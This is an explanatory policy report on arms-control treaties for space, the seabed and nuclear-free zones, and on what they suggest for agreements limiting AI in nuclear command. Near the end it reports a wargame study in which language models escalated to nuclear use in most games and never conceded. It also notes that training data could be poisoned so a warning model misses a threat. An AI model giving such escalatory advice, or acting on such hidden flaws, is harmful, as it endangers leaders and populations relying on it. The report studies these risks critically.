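If Russia did launch Sputnik-S, the treaty has no procedure for finding out what was on board. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) proposes one that uses the natural radiation in Cosmos 2553's orbit. Fast protons there would strike the uranium casing of a thermonuclear bomb and knock out neutrons, which a small inspector satellite could look for from 4 kilometres away. In a little over seven days, its detector would register about five of these neutrons on average, which gives it a 99 per cent chance of detecting at least one. It would register almost no false counts in that time.

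This method needs no permission from the satellite's owner, but it works only in orbits with many fast protons and requires knowing which satellite to suspect. A state could hide a warhead among thousands of commercial satellites. Huber calculates that 69 inspector satellites, each firing a weak beam of high-energy light at its targets, could check all of Starlink in five years with a 90 per cent chance of finding one warhead. Checking a random tenth of the network would take only 17 inspectors, but a state that had hidden five warheads would have only a 37 per cent chance of being caught. Huber assumes that the satellites' owners would have agreed to the inspections, because the beam adds to the satellites' radiation dose and the inspectors have to come close.

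Both designs exist only as calculations and simulations. Experts who met in Geneva in May 2026 concluded that states could strengthen the ban, but probably not by renegotiating the treaty, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026). The same group of institutes later proposed measures such as inviting foreign inspectors to examine satellites before launch.

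### Pressure on the definitions

As far as anyone knows, every country has obeyed Article IV for 59 years. The ban is short and clear, and for most of that time countries gave up little by obeying it. McNamara said in 1967 that a bomb left in orbit would be exposed to attack and would give the enemy extra warning, and that missiles on the ground were more accurate. Armed forces and economies now depend on large satellite networks, so a nuclear weapon in orbit could be more valuable than it was then.

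Disputes over the treaty have so far been about what its words cover. McNamara read "in orbit" as "in full orbit", which allowed the Soviet Union to deploy a weapon designed to enter orbit. The treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them, so Sputnik-S, if it exists, would be legal until it was circling the Earth. Russia would by then have done nearly all the work of a breakout without breaking any rule.

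An agreement on AI could have the same gap. If it banned only the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, a state could build the software, test it on simulated attacks and keep it ready to install. Negotiators could narrow the gap by also banning tests of the software and its connection to the launch system, much as SALT II banned the fractional orbital missile by name. They would also need to agree on the main definitions before signing. In 1967 American officials decided what "in orbit" meant only after the Soviet tests, when they had other reasons to avoid a quarrel with Moscow.

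## The Seabed Treaty: no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from the coast. It entered into force in 1972. Like the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, it banned weapons from a place where nobody was known to have put them. Critics say that it banned something nobody planned to do, a claim that can be checked against declassified American records from 1968 and 1969.

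### What the treaty forbids and permits

Article I, as printed in the Irish Treaty Series' *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons* (1972), bans states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed or in the rock beneath it. It also bans them from building launch sites or other facilities "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons", and from helping another state do any of this. Closer to shore, the rule depends on whose coast it is.

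| Part of the seabed | The coastal state | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 miles from the coast | Banned | Banned |
| Within 12 miles, but outside territorial waters | Legal | Banned |
| Beneath territorial waters | Legal | Legal if the coastal state agrees |

In 1971 the United States and some other countries claimed only three miles of territorial waters. An early draft of the treaty would arguably have let another state put nuclear weapons four miles off such a country's coast. Polish and Dutch delegates objected, and the final text ruled this out.

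The treaty does not affect missile submarines, which were by far the most important nuclear weapons at sea. James Leonard, the American delegate, explained the ban's limits to the Geneva disarmament talks in October 1969, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969). A nuclear mine anchored to the seabed would be illegal, but a submarine could anchor or rest on the bottom because the treaty would treat it like any other ship. Conventional weapons and military sensors are legal anywhere on the seabed.

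Leonard also said that the ban did not cover research stations or commercial installations unless they were specifically designed for weapons of mass destruction. A launcher designed for nuclear missiles would be illegal even if it could also fire conventional ones. The phrase "specifically designed" would leave a large loophole in an agreement on AI, because many AI models are general-purpose. A model trained to write software is not specifically designed to launch missiles, even if an air force later connects it to a launch system.

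### From full demilitarisation to a narrower ban

The negotiations began with a much wider idea than a ban on nuclear weapons. In August 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, made a proposal at the United Nations that led the General Assembly to study how to reserve the seabed for peaceful purposes. In March 1969 the Soviet Union presented a draft treaty that would have banned all military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles and opened every installation there to other parties on a reciprocal basis, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*.

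Time's *Hands Beneath the Sea* reported that the United States followed Soviet submarines with listening devices fixed to the ocean floor, and that it would have had to unplug them under the Soviet draft. The American draft, presented in May 1969, banned only fixed weapons of mass destruction, and the ban would have started three miles from the coast.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want a treaty. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, written to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, reported that the chiefs' staff expected to lose that argument and would fight over the wording instead. The chiefs wanted to ban only fixed weapons, limit the coastal zone to three miles, keep the option of placing weapons near other countries' coasts, and have no inspections. Keeny and Halperin predicted that the United States would end up also banning weapons that crawled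 along the seabed, in return for a Soviet agreement to leave other military activities out of the treaty.

The superpowers had swapped their usual positions on inspection. The Soviet Union was offering to open installations, and the Pentagon was refusing. In *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, Ware (1969) acknowledged that this reversed a long-held American view that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection, and gave the impracticality of inspecting the deep sea as the reason. The Joint Chiefs were more candid in an attached paper, which said that the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other nation, while the Soviet Union was thought to have little or nothing to inspect. The Soviet Union could therefore accept inspectors at little risk, as it had in Antarctica, where it also had little to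 hide.

In August 1969 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for full demilitarisation and conceded that nobody would have a right to enter seabed installations. It still wanted a 12-mile zone, and it wanted the word "fixed" removed. The director of the US arms control agency urged Washington to negotiate on that basis. Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, called the three-mile proposal apparently non-negotiable. The Pentagon worried that accepting 12 miles would weaken its position in separate talks about passage through straits. The two governments nevertheless presented a joint draft on 7 October with a 12-mile zone and without the word "fixed".

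Coastal states then objected to the inspection rules. They had exclusive rights to the oil and minerals of their continental shelves, which extend well beyond 12 miles, and feared that foreign ships might use verification as an excuse to interfere there. The United Nations' *Preventing an arms race on the sea-bed* records that several states wanted these rights protected. They also wanted to take part in any verification near their coasts and to have international arrangements for carrying it out. Canada proposed detailed procedures. India asked how anyone could verify the ban if a nuclear power could refuse access to its installations.

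The superpowers accepted much of the Canadian plan but not a right of entry. The treaty went through three revisions before the General Assembly approved it in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. Under Article IV, the treaty does not affect any state's claims over the sea or the seabed. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969) shows that the Americans had borrowed a similar clause from the Antarctic Treaty for their own draft.

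### How a state can check

Suppose a Norwegian survey ship found an unexplained steel structure on the floor of the Atlantic. Article III would let Norway observe it, provided the ship did not interfere with the owner's activities. The Joint Chiefs noted that existing law already allowed a state to photograph an object on the seabed, X-ray it and measure its emissions, but not to take it apart.

If Norway still had reasonable doubts, it would have to consult the state responsible for the structure. If doubts remained after that, Norway would notify all the other parties, and the states concerned would have to cooperate on further procedures "as may be agreed", which could include an inspection. Countries in the region and any other party that asked could take part. Norway would send everyone a report at the end. But because the states concerned have to agree on the procedures, the state responsible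 for the structure could refuse to let anybody inside.

A structure is easier to inspect if nobody claims it than if its owner is known. Norway would first have to ask the other parties whose it was, starting with those in the region. If no owner came forward, Norway could carry out the inspection itself, after inviting the neighbouring states to join in.

As a last resort, Norway could take the matter to the Security Council. This would help little against a permanent member, which could veto any action, as Russia did with the 2024 resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit. Norway could also ask another party for help at any stage, or use UN procedures. These options matter to countries without deep-sea equipment.

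American officials thought they could do without a right to enter installations because a useful force on the seabed would be hard to hide. In May 1968 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told a meeting of senior officials that the United States would find a large deployment but might miss one that was "sneaky and small", according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said this sounded like the problem with the Outer Space Treaty. The State Department also considered entry dangerous because an inspector would have to get into a pressurised structure at great depth, perhaps with equipment made for that one installation.

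The first review conference, in 1977, noted that no party had needed the procedures for consultation, inspection or referral to the Security Council. The American delegate said that their practical effectiveness was therefore untested. The Dutch delegate said that the Netherlands, and presumably most other countries at the conference, could not detect a violation and had to rely on the great powers for information. The second conference, in 1983, called the treaty important and effective. The third, in 1989, concluded that the parties had faithfully kept to Article I, a conclusion welcomed in a draft United Nations resolution. These findings rest on a lack of complaints rather than on any inspection.

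### Banning an option that nobody had chosen

American records largely support the critics' claim that nobody planned to put nuclear weapons on the seabed. At the May 1968 meeting, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, listed the systems the Pentagon was considering. They included "Rocksite", a set of tunnels for missiles under the ocean floor, and "Turtle", a vehicle that would crawl or sit on the bottom. None of the systems was in the five-year development programme.

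One official pointed out that a small experimental submarine had cost $60 million and that a seabed weapons system would cost enormously more. Donald Hornig, the president's science adviser, worried about theft and accidental triggering, and doubted that the United States would want many nuclear weapons far from its shores. Missile submarines could already hide at sea without these problems. The choice of topic was also partly a matter of convenience. Smith wrote in March 1969 that the seabed was the only item at the Geneva talks that "appears to be negotiable".

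The treaty cancelled no programme, but the Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep the option of putting nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. They wrote in April 1969 that the main issue was the risk to possible future programmes, and warned that a treaty could do "grave harm". Wheeler had argued a year earlier that better Soviet weapons might make the ocean floor a good place for American missiles within 20 years. The United States also had better access to the sea than the Soviet Union, which had more land to spread its missiles across.

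Supporters of the treaty argued for acting before any weapons were deployed. William Foster, Smith's predecessor, told the 1968 meeting that "non-armament" was usually much easier than disarmament. A year later, the State Department warned in its instructions that agreement might be impossible once deployments had started. By then a navy would have crews, contractors and war plans that depended on the weapons, and it would have to replace any weapons it gave up.

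The negotiation offers some evidence for this. The United States agreed to ban missile silos on the seabed, which it had not built, but refused to give up the listening devices it was already using. The comparison is imperfect because the devices were also more useful than silos would have been, which is presumably why the navy had installed them. Still, once the devices were in place, the Soviet proposal to remove all military equipment had very little chance.

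Acting early also has drawbacks. The Joint Chiefs complained that too little was known about the deep ocean to foresee what a treaty would rule out. Sweden warned that states might treat a partial ban as permission for everything it left out. Article V committed the parties to negotiate further limits, but by 1977 they had not done so, and the United States said further work on the seabed alone was not justified.

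The treaty probably prevented little that would otherwise have happened. States gave up little by accepting it, and its value lies more in restraining them if they later change their minds. Nobody knows whether it would do so, because seabed missiles have never become attractive enough to test it. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was just as easy to accept in 1967, and it has come under pressure now that such a weapon could disable large satellite networks.

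The same argument applies to AI, and so does the objection, which here is that no leader would hand over the nuclear launch decision anyway. Armed forces would give up little today by accepting a ban on a use they have not adopted, but such a ban might be impossible to get in ten years. Governments would probably insist on keeping the AI systems they already rely on, as the United States kept its listening devices, so an exclusion is likely to cover less the longer they wait.

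### Sensors, uncrewed vehicles and torpedoes

Seabed sensors remain legal, even those that help one navy find another's missile submarines. A sensor built to set off a nuclear mine would be illegal, because it would be part of a facility designed for using a nuclear weapon.

Uncrewed vehicles are harder to classify. In 1969, Leonard explained that any vehicle that can navigate in the water above the seabed counts as a ship, without mentioning a crew. On that reading, an uncrewed submarine could legally carry a nuclear weapon and rest on the bottom, whether a person or AI controlled it. A vehicle that could only crawl along the seabed would not count as a ship, so the ban should cover it if it carried a nuclear weapon.

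An uncrewed vehicle, however, could stay on the bottom far longer than a crewed submarine, and eventually it would be hard to distinguish from a weapon placed there. American officials anticipated this problem. In 1968 Rusk said that a submarine with a fixed anchor would be "in trouble" under the proposed ban, and Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted officials to work out how long a submarine could sit on the bottom, but the treaty sets no time limit.

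Whether the treaty bans Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead, depends on how it is deployed. The reactor doesn't matter, because Leonard said the ban would not affect nuclear power. A Poseidon fired from a submarine would be legal, since it would never be placed on the seabed. If Russia left one in a capsule on the ocean floor to await a signal, Article I, read naturally, would ban both the torpedo and the capsule. Russia could argue that the torpedo was a vehicle resting on the bottom, as submarines are allowed to do.

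Such a capsule would also be much smaller than the installations American officials expected to detect in the 1960s. A state that found one could photograph it but, if the owner was known, could not open it without the owner's consent. The parties have no meeting planned to settle these questions. They held their third and last review in 1989. In 1992 the Conference on Disarmament, which succeeded the body that negotiated the treaty, saw no need for a fourth, according to NTI's *Seabed Treaty*.

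## Nuclear-weapon-free zones

Unlike the Antarctic, space and seabed treaties, nuclear-weapon-free zones cover inhabited countries, whose governments create the zones themselves. These governments agree not to make, acquire or host nuclear weapons, and then ask the nuclear powers to respect that decision. More than 100 countries belong to one of five such zones, which cover most of the Southern Hemisphere and part of Central Asia.

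| Treaty | Region | Signed | Members | Nuclear powers that have ratified the promise not to attack members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Latin America and the Caribbean | 1967 | 33 | China, France, Russia, UK, US |
| Rarotonga | South Pacific | 1985 | 14 | China, France, Russia, UK |
| Bangkok | Southeast Asia | 1995 | 10 or 11 | None |
| Pelindaba | Africa | 1996 | 43 | China, France, Russia, UK |
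| Central Asia | Central Asia | 2006 | 5 | China, France, Russia, UK |

These figures are from spring 2026. They come from the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, a collection of treaty texts and records, and *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026), a study for Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risks. Their figures for Southeast Asia differ because the study includes Timor-Leste, which joined the regional organisation ASEAN in October 2025.

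### Different promises for members and outsiders

Members of a nuclear-weapon-free zone renounce nuclear weapons everywhere. Australia, for example, may not own one even outside the South Pacific. A zone is therefore a capability ban for its members but a domain exclusion for the nuclear powers, which keep their arsenals and agree only to respect the zone.

Members may still run nuclear reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks that they do not divert the material to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, resemble an audit. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium each plant holds and reports what enters and leaves. Inspectors then measure the stock and compare it with the records:

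material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should have 210 left. If inspectors find only 202, 8 kilograms are missing, an amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium, a loss of 8 kilograms could be hard to tell from measurement error, so inspectors also use cameras and tamper-proof seals. The Central Asian treaty is the only zone treaty that requires members to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

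Most of the treaties also have a procedure for cases where one member suspects another of a violation. In Southeast Asia, a committee of member states has three weeks to reject a request for an inspection as frivolous or abusive. If the committee accepts the request, the inspection should take place within three weeks of the accused state receiving the request. Three IAEA inspectors carry it out, none of them from the accusing or the accused state.

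The nuclear powers make their promises in protocols attached to each treaty. According to the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*, the protocols are legally binding and commit the powers to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Diplomats call the second promise a negative security assurance. Some treaties have further protocols, such as one that bans nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The four newer treaties open their non-use protocols only to China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan cannot sign them.

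### How the Latin American treaty began

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The superpowers came close to war before the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. Other Latin American governments had little influence over the crisis, although a nuclear war would have endangered them too. Six months later the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico called for a regional agreement to keep nuclear weapons out. In February 1967 negotiators in Mexico City finished the Treaty of Tlatelolco, named after a district of the city. Article 1 requires members to prevent anyone from storing, installing or deploying nuclear weapons on their territory, which would rule out another deployment like the one in Cuba.

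The negotiators disagreed about when the treaty should take effect. Mexico wanted it to bind whichever countries ratified it, while Brazil wanted to wait until everyone had joined. Article 29 accommodated both. It set four conditions for the treaty to take effect: every eligible country in the region had to ratify it, outside states with territories there had to ratify one protocol, all the nuclear powers had to ratify another, and members had to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA. But any country could waive some or all of these conditions for itself, and one that waived them all was bound at once, even if its neighbours had not joined.

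Mexico waived the conditions in September 1967. Barbados became the eleventh country to do so on 25 April 1969, which gave the treaty enough members to set up its agency. Without the waiver, the treaty could not have taken effect before October 2002, when Cuba became the last of the 33 countries to ratify.

| Country | Signed | Ratified | Waived the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | February 1967 | September 1967 | September 1967 |
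| Brazil | May 1967 | January 1968 | May 1994 |
| Chile | February 1967 | October 1974 | January 1994 |
| Argentina | September 1967 | January 1994 | January 1994 |
| Cuba | March 1995 | October 2002 | October 2002 |

Brazil was the second country to ratify, but it did not waive the conditions and so stayed outside the treaty's obligations for another 26 years. Brazil and Argentina were then rivals, and both enriched uranium outside international safeguards. Their relations improved in the 1980s as civilian governments replaced military ones. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, whose inspectors check the nuclear material in both countries, and only then did they accept the regional treaty. Cuba held out longest, partly in protest at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

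The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, also has a loophole. Article 18 lets members set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging a canal, even with devices similar to those in weapons. Argentina and Brazil wanted to keep that right, but a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. The South Pacific, African and Central Asian treaties avoided the problem by banning all nuclear explosive devices, whatever their purpose.

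The Latin American agency, OPANAL, has a permanent secretariat in Mexico City, a council of five members and a general conference every two years. Members report to it twice a year that nothing prohibited has happened on their territory. Samuel and colleagues attribute much of the zone's strength to this routine, because it gives a government worried about a neighbour an obvious place to raise the matter. Other zones have less support. Africa's nuclear commission got a secretariat only in 2015, six years after its treaty took effect, and is still short of staff. The Central Asian zone has no permanent body, and its officials have had trouble retrieving documents they had already signed.

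### Ships, islands and reservations

A submarine carrying nuclear missiles can sail through any of these zones without breaking the treaty. The newer treaties protect existing rights of navigation or let each member decide whether foreign ships and aircraft may visit, and the Latin American treaty does not mention transit. None of them sets a limit on how long a visit can last before it counts as stationing a weapon.

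Navies with nuclear weapons generally refuse to say which of their ships carry them, so a host government often cannot know whether a visiting ship is nuclear-armed. In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer for this reason, and it later banned nuclear-armed ships by law. Australia belongs to the same nuclear-weapon-free zone but has continued to receive American warships without asking what they carry.

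The nuclear powers have also attached reservations to their promises, covering transit, self-defence and what happens if a member breaks the treaty. When the United States ratified the Latin American protocol in 1971, for example, it said that an attack by a member with the help of a nuclear power would violate the treaty. Article 12 of the Central Asian treaty leaves members' earlier agreements intact, and some members had a defence pact with Russia. Western governments worried that Russia could use the pact to bring nuclear weapons back to the region.

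Governments disagree over whether the African treaty covers Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean that hosts a large American military base. The island belongs to the Chagos Archipelago, which the United Kingdom has long administered and Mauritius claims. African governments regard the archipelago as part of the zone. The British government ratified the protocols but said it did not accept this, and Russia responded that it would not consider itself bound there either. The protocol for outside states with territory in the zone is open only to France and Spain, so the United Kingdom cannot use it to apply the treaty on the island.

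In 2025 the United Kingdom and Mauritius signed a treaty to transfer sovereignty over Diego Garcia to Mauritius while keeping the base there. Mauritius ratified the African treaty in 1996, so if it gains sovereignty, it will have to prohibit nuclear weapons from being stationed on the island, though it could still admit ships and aircraft that carry them. Samuel and colleagues found that Africa's nuclear commission has no clear procedure for raising such a case with an outside government.

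None of the five nuclear powers has signed the Southeast Asian protocol. The Bangkok treaty covers its members' land, territorial waters and exclusive economic zones, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. The protocol also bans the use of nuclear weapons anywhere in this area, whoever the target is. If the United States signed, it would be promising not to use a nuclear weapon against an enemy fleet in a large part of the South China Sea. The nuclear powers have offered to sign with reservations, but ASEAN has refused the offer. One official told Samuel and colleagues that ASEAN had consulted the powers too little when drafting the treaty. Another problem is that the chair of ASEAN, who leads the talks, changes every year.

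Malaysia announced in July 2025 that China had promised to sign without reservations, but the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* still showed no signatures in March 2026. Samuel and colleagues also mention a rumour that the United States is interested, but they do not think that signature is close. ASEAN is under some pressure to be more forceful about nuclear weapons in general. In October 2026, *ASEAN should press its Plus Three partners on denuclearization* (Purba 2026) urged it to abandon quiet diplomacy and demand frank answers from China, Japan and South Korea at the November summit.

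The Central Asian protocol was easier to agree on, partly because the region is landlocked. The treaty covers only the members' land, inland waters and airspace, so no nuclear power had to give up freedom of movement at sea.

A newer argument concerns technology the treaties do not ban. Under the AUKUS agreement, Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. The South Pacific treaty bans nuclear explosives but not naval reactors, and the three governments say the plan is consistent with it. Many people in the region think the submarines violate the spirit of the treaty. Samuel and colleagues suggest extra inspections might reassure these critics.

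### What the zones have changed

No member of a zone has nuclear weapons today. It is harder to know how many would have them without the zones, because most members never tried to build any and nearly all had also promised not to in the global Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Some governments had already decided to disarm before they joined a zone. South Africa built a small arsenal but dismantled it before the African treaty opened for signature. Kazakhstan inherited Soviet warheads and gave them up more than a decade before it joined the Central Asian zone.

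Argentina and Brazil are better evidence that the zones matter. Both had rejected the NPT as unfair because it allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons. The regional treaty applied the same rules to all its members, and both countries accepted it before they joined the NPT. Argentina joined the regional treaty in 1994 and the NPT in 1995, and Brazil joined the NPT in 1998. The regional treaty gave them an acceptable way to make their restraint permanent, though it did not end their rivalry.

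Samuel and colleagues argue that the zones also keep nuclear weapons out of local disputes, since governments do not have to plan for a neighbour's bomb. This is plausible, but their evidence comes largely from interviews with officials who represent the zones and have reason to think well of them. Samuel and colleagues do report one serious doubt, around 2010, when there were allegations that Myanmar was interested in nuclear weapons, though Southeast Asia remained free of them.

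The zones have less effect on the nuclear powers. France tested nuclear weapons in the South Pacific until January 1996 and signed the South Pacific zone's protocols that March, after its last test. The United States has ratified only the Latin American protocols. No nuclear power has used a nuclear weapon against a member of a zone, but this is little evidence that the zones work, because none has used one against any country since 1945.

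During the Falklands War of 1982, a protocol to the Latin American treaty affected where British warships went but did not keep nuclear weapons out of the war zone. Some of the ships left for the South Atlantic with nuclear depth charges on board, as the Ministry of Defence admitted in 2003. Under the protocol, the United Kingdom had promised to apply the treaty to its territories in the region, including the Falklands. According to the ministry, ships carrying the weapons stayed out of the islands' territorial waters and so did not breach that promise.

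The powers have also avoided extending their promises. Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China, declared itself nuclear-weapon-free in 1992 and sought a binding guarantee. The powers gave it political declarations instead, most recently in 2012, because they did not want to set a precedent for single countries. The protocols also do not limit the size of anyone's arsenal. Central Asian governments renewed their call for disarmament on their zone's twentieth anniversary in September 2026 (Asagiri, 2026, *Central Asia Marks 20 Years of Its Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone*).

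### Could a region exclude AI?

There is already some interest in regional rules on military AI. A United Nations resolution from October 2025, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, calls for human control over nuclear command systems that include AI, and asks regional forums, among others, to help develop common understandings. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. But the countries in the existing zones have no nuclear weapons to command, so a regional AI-free zone would need to cover something else.

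A regional AI treaty modelled on nuclear-weapon-free zones could exclude AI from certain functions, though it could not ban AI altogether, since people in every region have it on their phones. For example, Southeast Asian governments could agree that no AI system will open the gates of a dam or fire a weapon without a person's approval. China and the United States could sign a protocol promising not to station weapons in the region that AI can fire without that approval. Neighbouring countries could begin without waiting for the rest of the world, as Latin American countries did when they banned nuclear weapons from their region.

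Such a zone would have nothing comparable to nuclear safeguards, which work because removing material leaves a shortfall. If someone takes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a reactor site, an inspector may notice that it is missing. But an engineer could copy an AI model from a hospital's computer to an air-defence battery, and the hospital would still have the model. Nuclear material is also difficult to make, whereas anyone can download an openly released model.

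Inspectors could count AI chips instead, as Scher and colleagues propose for their ban on superintelligence. But the count would not show whether a country was obeying a rule about dams and weapons, because the same chip can run both permitted and forbidden programs. The model might also run on chips outside the zone, which the inspectors would not have counted.

The complaint procedures would be easier to copy, though they are slow. The Southeast Asian timetable allows about six weeks between a request and an inspection. A government could not dismantle a uranium enrichment plant in that time without leaving traces, but it could delete an AI model in minutes.

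The arrangement between Argentina and Brazil may be a better starting point. Engineers from neighbouring countries could regularly visit each other's dams and power stations to check that the controls still need a person to operate them. They would inspect switches, cables and control-room procedures, and would not have to locate every copy of an AI model.

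## Keeping AI out of nuclear command and control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. None of them has promised to keep AI out of the systems used to warn of an attack, prepare options and advise leaders. Britain's promise applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". An agreement to exclude AI from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would go further than these promises, and its effect would depend on which parts of NC3 it covered.

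### From warning to launch

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes the five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine. Jack Shanahan is a retired general who once led the Pentagon's work on AI. Four functions form a chain from sensor to missile: warning, planning, decision and execution. The fifth is maintaining the weapons and training their crews.

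Early warning is already heavily automated. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, radars track incoming objects, and computers combine the results. Many nuclear-armed states have explored adding AI to this work, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 study by Su, Wan and colleagues for the Swedish institute SIPRI. The study found no direct link, however, between AI and the early-warning systems that China is building and India wants to buy.

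In planning, military staff prepare attack options, mostly long before a crisis. AI could help them revise these options as targets move, for example by searching satellite images for mobile missile launchers. Shanahan also expects language models to influence planning through ordinary staff work, such as analysing a mission or drafting an assessment.

A political leader hears the assessment, consults advisers and chooses an option. AI could summarise the evidence for the leader or recommend a response. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", though always under human authority.

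Execution means checking that the order is genuine, sending it to the forces and launching the weapons. The best-known automated system for this stage is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s. If an attack had cut off the leadership, a small crew in a bunker could have launched rockets that broadcast the order to the remaining missiles. Perimeter needed sensors and radio links but no AI in the modern sense.

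Accounts differ on how much AI is used in nuclear command today. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. A year later, Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so, but did not name a system. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects published by China's armed forces. None involved nuclear decisions, though the most secret projects would probably not appear in published requests. On this evidence, AI is close to nuclear command in several countries, but nobody outside their governments can say how much of it is already part of the command system.

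The three strengths of rule would have very different effects at each stage.

| Stage | An absence rule would forbid | An advice-only rule would forbid | A human-approval rule would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | AI that detects launches or combines sensor data | AI that can put nuclear forces on higher alert | AI that does so without a person's approval |
| Planning | AI that suggests targets or drafts attack options | AI that can load new targets into missiles | AI that loads them without a person's approval |
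| Decision | AI that briefs the leader or recommends a response | AI that can pass a decision on to the forces | AI that passes on a decision the leader has not made |
| Execution | AI anywhere in the systems that send and carry out the order | AI that can send a launch order or fire a missile | AI that does either without a person's authorisation |

Under the two weaker rules, AI could generate every alarm, option and recommendation that reaches the leader. The absence rule would prevent this, but states would first have to agree on what NC3 includes. Su and colleagues found that in China the term refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for monitoring, planning and managing forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. If the rule also covered the upkeep of weapons, it would ban using AI to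 improve their safety and security, which Shanahan thinks could be very useful and carry little risk.

### False alarms and scarce data

On 26 September 1983, the computers of Oko, a new Soviet network of warning satellites, indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He was right, as the satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from clouds rather than rocket engines.

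Oko was only partly automated, and Su and colleagues use the incident to show the danger of relying on immature or poorly tested systems. A better system would make fewer mistakes, but it could still raise false alarms over years of continuous use. Suppose a model checks the sensor data once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks. It would raise a false alarm about every two years. Since real attacks are much rarer than that, almost every alarm would be false.

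Engineers would also struggle to show that a model was even this reliable. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so they have no recordings of one to train or test a model on. They could use simulations, but a model that does well in them may fail on signals nobody thought to simulate, such as sunlight on clouds. According to an RSIS analysis, an enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the model ignored a particular threat, and the flaw might stay hidden until a crisis.

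Historical crises are also scarce. Su and colleagues explain that this pushes developers of decision aids towards large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of general text rather than records of nuclear crises. Several research groups have tested such models in simulated conflicts and often found that they escalate.

In a King's College London study that attracted wide press coverage in February 2026, Kenneth Payne had three commercial models play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. Most of the strikes were limited rather than all-out attacks on the other country, but no model ever gave in, even when losing.

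Twenty-one games is a small number, and newer models have since replaced all three. A model playing a leader faces no real consequences, and how the researcher writes the scenario can affect how aggressively it plays. The results therefore don't predict what would happen in a real crisis, but they are a good reason not to assume that a language model will advise caution, especially if the officers using it have no record of real crises to check its advice against.

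### Deference and decision time

Petrov had reason to doubt his computers, because the system was new and the attack it reported did not look like the one he had been trained to expect. It would be harder for an officer to overrule a model that had never been wrong in their ten years of working with it. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement automation bias, and Shanahan expects it to be worse under stress and time pressure. Su and colleagues warn that operators may eventually mistake a machine's suggestions for their own conclusions.

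AI could give a leader more or less time to decide. It can analyse sensor data faster than people can, so if a model does in one minute what used to take analysts five, a president could gain four minutes to think. But commanders may come to expect a decision four minutes sooner, and the rival state may speed up too.

AI in an attacker's weapons can also shorten the time a defender has to check a warning and choose a response. AI Frontiers says this has traditionally been roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Gliding hypersonic missiles, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut it to under 10 minutes because the defender detects them later.

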